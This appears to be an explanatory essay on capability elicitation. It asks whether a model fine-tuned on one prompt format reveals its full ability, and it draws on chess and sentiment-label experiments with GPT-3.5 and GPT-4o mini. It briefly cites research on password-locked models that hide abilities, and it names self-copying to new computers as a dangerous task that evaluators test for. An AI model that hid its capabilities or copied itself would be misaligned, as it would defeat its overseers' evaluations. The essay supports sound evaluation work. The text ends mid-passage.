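# Does a model's fine-tuned score on one prompt format limit what it can do on other formats?

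## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one word or piece of a word (a token) at a time. The companies that build such models, and the government institutes that check them, test whether a model can help with tasks such as writing malicious software or growing a dangerous pathogen. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers asked badly. To guard against this, testers sometimes fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task they worry about. They then test it again and treat the new score as roughly the highest anyone could get from the model.

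Researchers usually fine-tune and test a model on one prompt format. Would someone using a different format get a better result on the same task? That depends on whether they can give the fine-tuned model new prompts, do their own fine-tuning of the original model, or only prompt the original model.

### Prompt formats

A prompt is the text a model receives. The prompt format, or template, is the fixed layout that holds the details of each task. It includes the wording around those details, their order, the separators, the division into chat messages and the required form of the answer. The three layouts below present the same content, a school question about the planets. The first follows the standard layout in *Isotropy Cliffs* (2026), a study of the internal representations of language models.

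```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?

Choices:
A: Mercury
B: Venus
C: Earth
D: Mars

Answer:
```

```
QUESTION- Which planet is closest to the Sun?
1. Mercury
2. Venus
3. Earth
4. Mars
ANSWER-
```

```
Here are four planets: Mercury; Venus; Earth; Mars.
Return the one closest to the Sun as a JSON object with the single key "answer".
```

A person who knows the answer will do equally well on all three layouts, though the correct output is "A" in the first, "1" in the second and a small piece of structured data in the third.

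*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) defines a template as a function T that takes a raw input X and its correct label Y and returns a pair (x, y), where x is the text the model reads and y is the text it should produce. Two formats can therefore differ in x, in y or in both, while X and Y stay the same.

There are many such functions. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) varied six components of a multiple-choice layout, including the capitalization of "Question", the mark after it and the style of the option numbers. Each component had between 4 and 16 possible values, so at least 4⁶ = 4,096 layouts are possible. Rewording the instruction or splitting the material across several chat messages would add more formats.

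### How much the format matters without fine-tuning

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurements. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten formats at random and computed the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Ten formats will rarely include both the best and the worst of several thousand, so these figures, if anything, understate the spread across all formats.

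Stronger models' scores vary less with the prompt. On ten tasks, Seleznyov and colleagues found a mean spread of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, against 16 to 19 for two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, though the two large models' scores still varied by 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks. A year later, the variation had almost disappeared in some tests. In *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, GPT-5.5's score fell by only 0.76% when it had to solve both the original and a reworded version of each problem. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the strongest models scored 97 to 99% on the American law-school entrance test with no special prompt, an expert persona or a constrained format.

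However, format can have little measurable effect when a model already gets nearly everything right. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, wrote the same invented facts as markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and asked five models to recall them. Up to about 64,000 tokens of material, every model scored 98–100% in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and 82–87% from each of the other three formats. This is a preprint by a single author, with 20 questions asked three times per condition, and the ranking of formats changes from model to model. Still, format made almost no difference when the task was easy but a large one near the limit of what the model could do. That should worry evaluators, because tests for dangerous abilities are mostly interesting near that limit.

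Part of the spread is unrelated to ability. Format compliance means that an output has a form the scorer can read, whether or not its answer is right. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) asked Phi-4 for a bare JSON object. In 85% of cases it began with a code-formatting mark instead, the scorer could read 2.8% of the outputs, and measured accuracy was 0.7%. The scorer can also be at fault. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering a science test, then scored the first character of each output. Apparent accuracy fell by 72–88%, but searching the same outputs for the stated answer recovered about 94% of the loss. A gap between two formats may therefore come from reasoning, compliance or scoring, and the raw scores do not show which.

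### Fine-tuning

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set during its original training. Fine-tuning adjusts them by training the model further on examples of a particular task.

In supervised fine-tuning the examples are pairs of a prompt x and a good response y. The training procedure changes the parameters θ so as to lower the loss

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(y | x; θ),

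where the sum runs over the N pairs and p is the probability that the model gives to the response. (In practice the sum goes token by token.) Both x and y have already passed through a template. When every dataset has only one template, Sadrieh speaks of single-template instruction fine-tuning, and this is the usual position of an evaluator. Nothing in the loss refers to any other layout of the same question. Whether an improvement carries over to one is something that only a test can settle.

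Reinforcement learning does not use example responses. The model writes its own attempts, a scorer gives each a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more probable. If the model almost never succeeds under the prompt format at the start, there is little to reinforce, so an unlucky choice of format can hinder training.

Either method can adjust all the parameters or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps each selected matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this reduces the number of adjustable values from about 16.8 million to about 1 million at r = 128, and to 65,536 at r = 8. The experiments in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves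 General Coding Capability* (2026) used rank 128 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of two coding models, to let them adapt as much as was practical. A smaller rank limits how much a model can adapt, so it can also lower a fine-tuned score, separately from any effect of the format.

### Elicitation and the five-step inference

Elicitation is any effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. It includes better prompts, fine-tuning, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Leaving aside luck and leaked test answers, every measured score is a lower bound on ability. If a model solves 60% of the problems in one test, someone more skilled at elicitation may get it to solve 80%.

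Fine-tuning narrows the gap between what a model scores and what it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* presents it as more robust than prompting and tests it on models whose abilities the researchers deliberately hid. But a fine-tuned score does not by itself give an upper bound on a model's capability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives some mundane reasons why supervised fine-tuning can fall short. For example, a model might do better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or the training might need more examples than the evaluator has.

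So an extra premise has to get the evaluator from "we reached this score" to "nobody will reach a much higher one". Chapman (2024), in *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, sets out what he takes to be the usual reasoning:

1. Choose a reasonable prompt format.
2. Build a set of high-quality examples and write them in that format.
3. Fine-tune the model on them and measure the score.
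4. Assume, usually without saying so, that models fine-tuned on other formats would score about as well.
5. Conclude that probably nobody else can get much better performance from the same model while spending much less money.

The fourth step, an assumption, is in dispute. The first three steps are work that an evaluator can do well or badly, and the conclusion is only as well supported as that assumption.

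Chapman rejects the assumption, but he first reconstructs the intuition behind it. On this view, the model's original training did nearly all of the hard work by building the machinery that performs the task. Fine-tuning only has to connect a new layout to that machinery, which takes little training. Teaching the model to do the task better than the machinery allows is far harder. Any competent fine-tuning run should therefore make the connection quickly and then stall at the same level, whatever the layout.

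If the intuition is right, models fine-tuned on different formats should end up with about the same score. They will not if training on some formats never fully draws out the model's ability, or does so only after far more training than the evaluator ran. An evaluator who sees one run stall cannot tell whether the model has reached its limit or is stuck in a bad format, because the curve is flat in both cases.

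Because of the cost clause in the conclusion, a government that spends a hundred times the evaluator's budget is not a counterexample. Chapman worries about many small actors who each fine-tune the same model on a format picked more or less at random. As an illustration, if 2% of plausible formats give a much higher score than the evaluator's, a single actor will probably miss them. But among 100 actors who choose independently, the chance that at least one finds such a format is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An upper bound has to hold for the luckiest actor, so the premise that most formats give similar results is too weak to establish one.

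### Three versions of the bound

Let S(i, j) be the score of a model fine-tuned on format i and tested on format j, with i = 0 for the original model. Higher is better; where an experiment reports an error rate, the inequalities below turn round. The comparison is fair only if the original model, the underlying examples, the amount of training and the test questions all stay fixed. The evaluator reports the matched score S(i, i), with the same format in training and testing. Let ε be a margin small enough to ignore, and let j range over the other formats that somebody might plausibly try. "The fine-tuned score is an upper bound" can then mean any of these:

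- The re-prompting version: S(i, j) ≤ S(i, i) + ε. The fine-tuned model does no better when it receives the task in another format. An evaluator can check this cheaply, since it takes no new training.
- The re-tuning version: S(j, j) ≤ S(i, i) + ε. Fine-tuning the original model afresh on another format does no better. This is the claim that the fourth step needs, and each format tried costs another training run. It matters wherever outsiders can download the model or pay for a fine-tuning service.
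- The prompt-only version: S(0, j) ≤ S(i, i) + ε. No prompt given to the original model beats the fine-tuned one. A failure here is the most embarrassing, because any user with a good prompt could then exceed the supposed maximum.

The following scores are invented. The evaluator has chosen format A, the other format is B, and ε is 3 points.

| Invented scores (%) | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
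| No fine-tuning | 35 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned on A | 60 | 41 |
| Fine-tuned on B | 52 | 78 |

The matched score is 60, so the bound is 63. The re-prompting version holds, because the model fine-tuned on A scores 41 on B. The re-tuning version fails, because fine-tuning on B gives 78. The prompt-only version also fails, because the original model scores 68 on B.

Training raised the model's score on A from 35 to 60 but lowered its score on B by 27 points. An evaluator who looked only at the middle row would see the trained model do worse when the format changed and would take this as support for the bound, when the result reflected the drop on B caused by training. A pass on the re-prompting version therefore cannot substitute for a pass on the other two.

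The re-tuning version implies the prompt-only version if fine-tuning on a format never lowers the score on that same format, so that S(0, j) ≤ S(j, j). When the re-tuning version also holds, S(0, j) ≤ S(j, j) ≤ S(i, i) + ε, so the prompt-only version holds too. This assumption is reasonable for good data and careful training, but it can fail when the examples are worse than what the model would have produced without fine-tuning.

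Published experiments rarely fill in the whole table, and each tests a particular version of the question. Chapman wrote the same chess games in two ways and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each. Comparing the resulting scores, S(i, i) and S(j, j), gives evidence about the re-tuning version. An experiment that trains on one template and tests on many fills in a row, which gives evidence about re-prompting. Testing the prompt-only version also requires the original model's scores, measured with prompts that someone has worked hard to improve.

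## Chess with GPT-3.5: two ways of writing the same game

In June 2024, Chapman published a chess study of gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. OpenAI has long since replaced it with far stronger models, so the error rates below don't apply to current systems.

Chess is well suited to comparing formats because anyone can write the same game in several ways without losing information, and a free program can evaluate every move. Chapman fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on two such formats and found that models trained on one kept making more illegal moves than models trained on the other.

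### Positions and measures

The test positions came from three sets of games:

- about 6,000 games between people on Lichess, a free chess site, with at least 30 minutes for each player;
- about 500 games that the chess engine Stockfish 16 played against itself, in all pairings of its strength levels 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20;
- about 300 games by gpt-3.5-turbo or its relative gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, under various prompts.

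Chapman picked a random point in each game, gave the model the moves up to there, and asked for the next one. The model therefore made single moves in other players' games and never played a full game itself. He excluded positions before the third turn because a model is much less likely to answer in the wrong format when it has a few moves to continue.

He sampled every move at temperature 1, which means each move was drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. A lower temperature would favour the most likely move. If the model puts 90% of its probability on one legal move and 10% on illegal ones, at temperature 1 it will play an illegal move 10% of the time, even though its most likely move is legal. Someone trying to get the best chess out of the model would probably lower the temperature, so the illegal-move rates in the study are not the lowest these models could reach.

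The main measure was the illegal-move rate, the share of outputs that are readable as chess moves but illegal in that position. Chapman separately counted outputs that failed to follow the format because they could never be a chess move, such as commentary or gibberish.

His other measure, regret, concerns the quality of legal moves. Stockfish 16, which plays far better than any human, scores the position after the model's move and again after the move it would have made itself. Regret is the difference:

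regret = V(after Stockfish's move) − V(after the model's move),

where V is Stockfish's score from the side of the player who is moving. If Stockfish's move leaves that player half a pawn ahead and the model's move leaves them a full pawn behind, the regret is 1.5 pawns. Zero means that the model did as well as the engine.

Regret was the weaker measure. It varied a lot between positions, which made the averages uncertain. It is also undefined for illegal moves, so to compare formats on equal terms, Chapman kept only the positions where no format had produced one. This removed many of the positions the models handled badly and left many where every format led to a nearly perfect move, so any real difference between formats will look smaller.

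### The two formats

Both formats normally use standard algebraic notation, in which "e4" means that a pawn moves to the square e4 and "Nc3" means that a knight moves to c3. The table shows the same opening in each format, with Black to play.

| Part of the prompt | One-block format | Move-by-move format |
|---|---|---|
| Message 1, from the user's side | `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3` | `e4` |
| Message 2, from the model's side | (none) | `e5` |
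| Message 3, from the user's side | (none) | `Nc3` |
| What the model must supply | Black's second move | Black's second move |

In the one-block format, a single message contains the whole game so far. In the move-by-move format, each move is a separate message, and the moves for the model's side appear as if the model had written them earlier in the conversation. A person who could play from one format could play from the other. Chapman remarks that the only extra work is skipping a couple of lines after each move.

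In both formats, a system message (an instruction placed before the conversation) preceded the moves. For the one-block format, it described the model as a chess tutor who receives game histories and suggests a move without commentary, at an Elo rating of 2000, the level of a strong club player. Chapman then changed the wording around the game. Different prompts dropped the rating, stated which colour the model was playing, listed sample outputs, or ended the user's message with a reminder to give only a move in algebraic notation. Some prompts combined several of these changes.

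For the move-by-move format the basic instruction was to play a game against the user. Here too he tried variants:

- numbering White's moves;
- using the tutor instruction, with the colour stated;
- adding the reminder at the end of the user's message;
- replacing the notation with phrases such as "knight to c3".

These variants become useful later, because they show which features of the layout do not explain the result.

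### Results before fine-tuning

Among the formats that nearly always produced a valid chess move, the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst slightly over 25%. If each move had the same independent chance of being illegal, a model with a 5% rate would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 13% of games, and a model with a 25% rate would do so in about one game in 100,000.

As one might guess, stating a colour in the prompt improved the model's accuracy when it played that colour and lowered it when it played the other, and removing the rating made very little difference. It is harder to explain why the reminder at the end of the user's message, which only repeated the task, greatly reduced illegal moves, or why the sample outputs greatly increased them.

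Chapman did not find it obvious why samples would hurt performance. One possible reason is that he made a mistake in one of them. The samples were "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#", but standard notation puts the piece's letter first, so the last should be "Raxd3#". Because the model continues patterns, the malformed sample may have led it to continue the game as if the record were unreliable. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the result shows that an evaluator can make a prompt worse while trying to improve it.

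The model was also sensitive to who had played the game. It did markedly better in games between strong Lichess players, rated 1800 or more, than in games between players below 1400. Chapman connects this with the way language models learn. A good predictor of chess records has to imitate weak players as well as strong ones, so the earlier moves in a game are evidence about how well the next one should be. (Games between weak players may also contain stranger positions, which would be harder for any model.)

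The move-by-move prompts gave more illegal moves and worse legal moves than the one-block prompts. At this stage, both groups looked to Chapman like parts of one wide range of prompt quality, and an evaluator might reasonably have expected fine-tuning to bring all the prompts to the same level.

### Results after fine-tuning

That expectation follows from the intuition Chapman attacks, that fine-tuning only connects a prompt to a skill the model already has. If this is true of chess, the models should end up with about the same error rate whatever format they trained on. They should also tend to choose the same moves if they are all using the same machinery.

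Chapman trained a separate copy of gpt-3.5-turbo for each format, using best-of-N fine-tuning. This method samples N candidate answers to each problem, keeps the best according to some judge, and trains the model on the answers kept. The model learns to produce on its first attempt what it could previously produce only as the best of several.

Both predictions held within the one-block format. The differences in wording that had mattered so much before training largely disappeared. But the illegal-move rates of all the fine-tuned models fell into two clusters, one for each layout, and the models trained on move-by-move prompts had the higher rates. Regret differed in the same direction, but less clearly.

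The prompts in the worse cluster all divided the game into alternating messages, and comparing the variants helps rule out other causes. Adding move numbers, the tutor instruction or the closing reminder did not bring a move-by-move model into the better cluster, although the one-block prompts used all three. Unfamiliar notation cannot fully explain the difference either, since most of the move-by-move prompts used the same algebraic notation as the one-block prompts.

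To test the second prediction, Chapman charted how often each pair of models gave the same move in the same position. The five models fine-tuned on one-block prompts agreed with one another more than any other group did. The models fine-tuned on move-by-move prompts did not converge like this. Even one-block prompts without fine-tuning agreed with the fine-tuned one-block models more often than the move-by-move models did. Chapman concludes that training on move-by-move prompts failed to activate the chess-playing behaviour that the one-block prompts reached.

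The chart supports him less directly than it may seem to. Two models that usually find the best move will often agree, even if they find it by different means, and models that make more mistakes will agree less because there are many wrong moves to choose from. Training can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer moves, which raises agreement between random draws. So part of the pattern would appear even if all the models used the same mechanism and some used it less reliably. Showing that the mechanisms differ would require examining the models' internals, which outsiders could not do with gpt-3.5-turbo.

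### An untuned model that did better

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI offered for completing text rather than for conversation, made illegal moves less often than any of the fine-tuned models. With no fine-tuning by Chapman, it made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. If every move carries the same independent risk, as assumed before, it would play 40 moves as Black without an illegal one in about 90% of games.

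This result and those of the fine-tuned chat models come from different prompts and different models. Comparing them therefore can't show that this result is GPT-3.5's true ability, or that the gap is the amount of ability fine-tuning failed to draw out.

Chapman gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the game in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual file format for chess games. A PGN file has a header with the event, the players and the result, followed by the moves. His header described a 2024 world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi and always listed the model's side as the winner. The chat model's prompts had no header. Carlini had tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023 with a similar header and player ratings of 2900 and 2800. He thought the ratings did not matter much, but he did not run a controlled comparison.

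The models themselves had different histories, and OpenAI did not publish enough to say how different. In November 2024 Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, set 13 language models against Stockfish on its easiest setting. As Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes the test, every model received the same request to act as a grandmaster and choose a move in standard notation, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well. Rauno, in *Rauno's Shortform*, lists the four explanations that Dynomight first considered:

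- large models learn chess in their original training, and later training to follow instructions destroys the skill;
- gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct saw more chess games than the others;
- the internal designs of the models differ in some way that matters;
- different kinds of training data compete with one another.

If the second of these is right, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have learned chess skills that gpt-3.5-turbo never did, and no format would have made the chat model play as well. Chapman also leaves the cause open, suggesting that either the chat format or the training for chat limited the model under every prompt he tried.

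Chapman could not confidently distinguish the untuned chat model, using its best prompts, from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on regret. When both produced legal moves in the positions he kept, the moves were about equally good. The models differed much more in how reliably they produced legal moves.

A simple program could close some of that gap by checking each move against the rules and prompting the model again whenever the move was illegal. If 25% of attempts were illegal and attempts were independent, only 1.6% of positions would still lack a legal move after three tries. The program would help less than this in practice, because a model that gets a piece's position wrong will tend to repeat the mistake. Still, Rauno reports that many of GPT-4's losses to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in an earlier set of games came from illegal moves. An evaluator who wanted to know how well the chat model could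 play with ordinary tools would want to repeat the comparison with this check.

### Which version of the bound this tests

Chapman tested each model on the format it had trained on, so his results apply to the re-tuning version of the bound. With i as the move-by-move format and j as the one-block format, the bound fails if the error rate S(j, j) is lower than S(i, i) by more than ε. S(j, j) was lower, and the gap was large enough to separate the two groups completely.

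Suppose an evaluator had fine-tuned the model on the move-by-move format and reported the result as the best anyone could get. An outsider could have beaten that result with the same model and games, at about the same cost, by putting the moves in one message. If the evaluator had chosen the one-block format instead, none of the alternatives Chapman tried would have beaten the reported result.

Chapman grants that a competent evaluator would probably have chosen the better format for chess, since the standard way to record a game is easy to find. He worries about tasks that have no standard format, such as an AI system copying itself to new computers and adapting to what it finds there. For these tasks, an evaluator has no strong reason to prefer one format, and a simple one that nobody has tried might work much better.

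Chapman did not take a model trained on one layout and test it on the other, so his study does not test the re-prompting version. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct beat all the fine-tuned models without being fine-tuned itself, but this does not show that the prompt-only version fails. That version compares a fine-tuned model with its own original, and Chapman's models were not fine-tuned from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

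### Was the training good enough?

Fabien Roger, who had worked on the experiments with password-locked models, welcomed the study in a comment but thought its title claimed too much. He said the result might reflect weak training or be peculiar to GPT-3.5 and chess. A second commenter agreed about the title but emphasized the training more, arguing that small changes in a fine-tuning setup can greatly affect the outcome for reasons that have little to do with prompt formats.

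Several of their doubts concern facts that Chapman did not report. Roger asked whether Chapman had done only one training run per format, because in Roger's own work on hidden messages, results had varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Chapman's confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of positions, and variation between training runs could add a good deal more.

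Luck alone is still a poor explanation for two clearly separate clusters. Models trained on different wordings of the same layout are rough repeats of one another. If each group had five models and only chance separated them, the probability that all five one-block models would score higher than all five move-by-move models would be 1 in 252. Something about the move-by-move layout made training less effective.

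That something could be a need for more training. Roger would not have been surprised if the model needed many more examples to play chess in an odd format, but a huge number would have surprised him. He also asked whether Chapman had tried different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and different numbers of passes through the data. In the password-locked experiments, a poor choice of either had made fine-tuning far too weak. He suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a very small LoRA adapter, which customers could not check.

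Work on much smaller models makes the concern about data plausible. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned language models with 28 million and 125 million parameters on 1,000 to 1,000,000 chess examples. The models learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems, and further passes through the data improved the results. If models this small can learn the rules by fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo could presumably have learned to read a game from separate messages, given enough examples.

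Roger's question about best-of-N suggests another way the layout could have weakened the training. Chapman says he held the training data constant, but he doesn't say how he generated the candidate moves. If they came from the model under each format, the worse format would have produced worse candidates, and so worse training examples. For example, if the model finds a strong move 30% of the time under one format and 10% under the other, four candidates per position would include at least one strong move in 76% of positions under the better format and 34% under the worse. Roger asked whether training on "gold samples", meaning high-quality answers from another source, would give the same result. These are easy to get in chess because Stockfish can supply a strong move for any position. If training on them closed the gap, the cause would be that the model had trouble finding good moves to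 learn from.

These objections only partly help an evaluator who relies on a fine-tuned score. If ten times as much data would have removed the difference, then formats do converge in the long run, and Chapman was wrong to suggest that fine-tuning cannot overcome a bad layout. But the usual inference also makes a claim about cost, and an outsider with a better layout and the original, smaller amount of data would still have done better than the evaluator for the same money.

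The objection is stronger if the training was done badly. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities should try several learning rates, repeat the training with different random starting points and use good examples. If the gap vanished under those conditions, that would show only that careless fine-tuning gives poor bounds. Chapman reported too little about his setup to rule this out. The second commenter concluded that one should be very careful about treating any particular fine-tuning run as an upper limit, but that a serious effort at fine-tuning may still draw out an ability more efficiently than a serious effort at prompting.

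### A notation that the model already knew

Roger's other main objection was that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in one notation during its original training, so a different layout might make it play worse for reasons that would not apply to most tasks. He compared this with GPT-4 doing worse when it has to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

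There is some evidence for the premise. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024), an account of Dynomight's later experiments, quotes a December 2023 OpenAI paper according to which GPT-4's original training data included chess games in PGN, all by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI published no such statement about GPT-3.5, but the GPT-4 data makes it more likely that the earlier model was trained on similar games. The moves in a PGN file form one continuous text, as in Chapman's one-block format, and are not split into messages between two speakers.

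A model's chess skill can depend closely on the details of such files. Adam Karvonen trained a small model, ChessGPT, only on PGN games, to predict the next character. It reached a rating of about 1300 and developed an internal representation of the board without being given the rules. PGN marks a check, an attack on the king, with a plus sign. The sign is redundant, because the earlier moves already determine whether the king is under attack. Yet Yusuf reports in *Checking out models* that when the sign was missing, ChessGPT had nearly a 40% chance of making an illegal move. It had apparently come to rely on the sign instead of working out from the board that the king was in check.

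Roger is probably right that chess in 2024 was an extreme case, since few tasks come with millions of examples in one fixed notation. The size of the effect is therefore a bad guide to other subjects, and Chapman's wording, which covered language models in general, went well beyond one model and one game. This is only limited reassurance about dangerous tasks, because a model may also have seen computer code or laboratory procedures mostly in a few customary layouts. An evaluator who writes the task in a new layout designed for easy scoring could put the model at the same kind of disadvantage.

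The post now carries the narrower title Roger suggested, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024). The experiment supports that narrower claim. Chapman's second study was on sentiment labels rather than chess.

### Later chess experiments

A week after the test with 13 models, Dynomight published a partial explanation. According to Willison, Dynomight now believed that the main difference was between models that complete text and models that hold conversations. Turning a chess game into a chat request made the moves much worse. But with enough work on the prompt, GPT-4o, a chat model newer than GPT-3.5, played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

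The two changes that helped most were showing the model three examples, each a game so far with a valid next move, and having it repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own. Repeating the moves gives the model no new information about the game, but it turns the chat request back into something like an ordinary chess record, a layout that suits the model. The next move then continues text the model has just written. Chapman's models had to answer with a move alone, so we can't tell from his results whether the move-by-move format would still have been worse if the models could first write out the game.

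*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already reported that ChatGPT plays better when every message repeats the full list of moves and asks only for the next move. It describes the resulting play as roughly as good as a decent club player's would be blindfold. This is one person's impression from a few games, but it fits the advantage of the one-block format in Chapman's tests.

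Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing. Willison gives no scores for either, so we can't tell from his account whether the prompt-only version of the bound holds.

Other reports suggest that a little fine-tuning is enough. In the comments on Dynomight's first post, a reader linked to a message from an OpenAI employee, and a reply interpreted it as saying that fine-tuning on 100 examples raises GPT-3.5 in chat mode to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A commenter on Rauno's summary recalled a claim that chat-trained models keep their chess skill and can recover it with a small amount of fine-tuning. If true, these claims may conflict with Chapman's finding that no fine-tuned chat model matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at making legal moves, but they are second-hand, and neither comment says how performance was measured. If it was measured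 by the strength of legal moves, there is no conflict, because Chapman's best prompts had already matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on regret.

In January 2025, Zhang, Han and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning alone produced ChessLLM, a model rated 1788 in matches against Stockfish. Their format used Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which describes the current position in one line of text. This may be a better layout than either of Chapman's, which list the moves and so require the model to work out where every piece stands. The rating also depended on allowing the model ten samples for each move, which gave it more chances to find a good one than Chapman's single sample did.

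Zhang and colleagues' result shows how well a fine-tuned language model can play with a suitable format and several attempts, but not how much the format contributed. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same games, once as a list of moves and once as separate messages, until more training no longer helped. None of these later experiments did this.

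## Sentiment labels with GPT-4o mini: same data, four encodings

In the chess study, Chapman tested each fine-tuned model on the kind of prompt it had trained on. Evaluators usually care about a wider range of situations. For example, someone testing whether a model could copy itself to new computers can write training examples for only a few of the situations it would meet, and has to hope that the training carries over to the rest. Later in 2024, Chapman ran a second experiment to see whether the format of the examples affects how far the training carries over.

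Chapman used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. It could already tell positive tweets from negative ones when asked. His prompt told the model to evaluate a text and output only the evaluation, but the prompt didn't mention sentiment. The original model did not do the task under this prompt, so fine-tuning had to draw out an ability that Chapman knew the model had.

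### The encodings and the tests

The training set had 256 tweets, split evenly between positive and negative. Chapman kept the tweets and the prompt the same and changed only the labels the model had to produce. Each label was a single token, so no encoding required a longer answer than another. He trained three models per encoding through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and tested them at several points during training on:

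- the training tweets;
- other tweets of the same kind, which the model had not seen;
- a French version, with the prompt and the tweets translated (models with word labels could answer in English or French);
- a reversed instruction, which announced a twist and told the model to output the opposite of its evaluation.

For the reversed instruction, Chapman swapped the correct labels. A model trained to label positive tweets "Horizontal" should now label them "Vertical". A model that got 95% of ordinary tweets right but ignored the reversal would score 5%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. To score well, a model had to both apply the encoding and follow the new instruction.

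| Encoding | Positive tweet | Negative tweet | Carried over to French | Ever carried over to the reversed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual digits | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Plain words | Positive | Negative | yes | yes |
| Swapped digits | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Unrelated words | Horizontal | Vertical | yes | no |

All four encodings also led to good scores on the unseen English tweets. Trouble following the answer format cannot explain the failures, because every model put nearly all of its probability on the two permitted labels.

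Chapman says that he could probably have predicted that the sensible encodings would generalize better, but an evaluator using the usual test on unseen tweets would not have seen this. A model trained on "Horizontal" and "Vertical" would have looked fine on that test, although training on the same tweets with "Positive" and "Negative" could give much better results on the reversed instruction. The re-tuning version of the bound fails here, but on a task outside the training data.

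*SALSA* (2025), a study of classification with language models, shows that fine-tuning can almost completely hide such a difference in the matched scores. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Before fine-tuning, a model scored 85.5% when "Y" meant yes and "N" meant no, and 44.7% when the meanings were swapped. Fine-tuning a separate copy on each version raised the scores to 95.4% and 94.0%. The gap shrank from 41 points to less than 2, but these scores don't show whether the two copies learned equally general rules.

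### Why equal scores can hide different rules

Many rules fit 256 labelled tweets. One is to judge the sentiment, give the required label, and then do whatever else the prompt asks. Another is to output "Horizontal" when the tweet is favourable and "Vertical" when it isn't, whatever the instruction says. Both rules give the right answer on every training example, so they have the same loss, and they do equally well on new tweets under the old prompt. Their outputs differ only when the instruction changes.

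*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner has marked the solutions with red arrows in one book and by hand in the other. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following the marks or by learning to play chess. Both methods get the same score on these two books, but only learning chess works on a new book.

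The effect can be very large. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times on the same data about whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) likewise found that BERT models trained identically except for the random seed relied on different shortcuts.

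These results support Chapman's explanation, but they also raise a doubt about his evidence, because three runs per encoding are few if luck alone can make models generalize so differently. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If every run had an even chance of passing the reversed test regardless of its encoding, the chance of all six runs with the odd encodings failing would be 1 in 64.

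### Hyperpolation

Chapman describes the problem as hyperpolation, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024). It means extending a pattern along a dimension that never varied in the examples. Chapman's training prompts were all in English and had the same instruction, so the French test and the reversed test both require hyperpolation.

Ord's definition is geometric. It uses known points x₁, …, xₙ, a new point x, and the weighted sums Σ αᵢxᵢ whose weights αᵢ add up to 1.

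- Interpolation: x is such a sum with every weight between 0 and 1, so it lies among the known points.
- Extrapolation: x is such a sum, but only if some weights fall outside that range. It lies beyond the known points, in a direction along which they vary.
- Hyperpolation: x is not such a sum at all.

If all the known points lie on one line across a sheet of paper, interpolation and extrapolation estimate values elsewhere on the line, and hyperpolation estimates values on the rest of the sheet.

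It may seem that points on a line can reveal nothing about the rest of the sheet, but sometimes they do. Ord gives the curve

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

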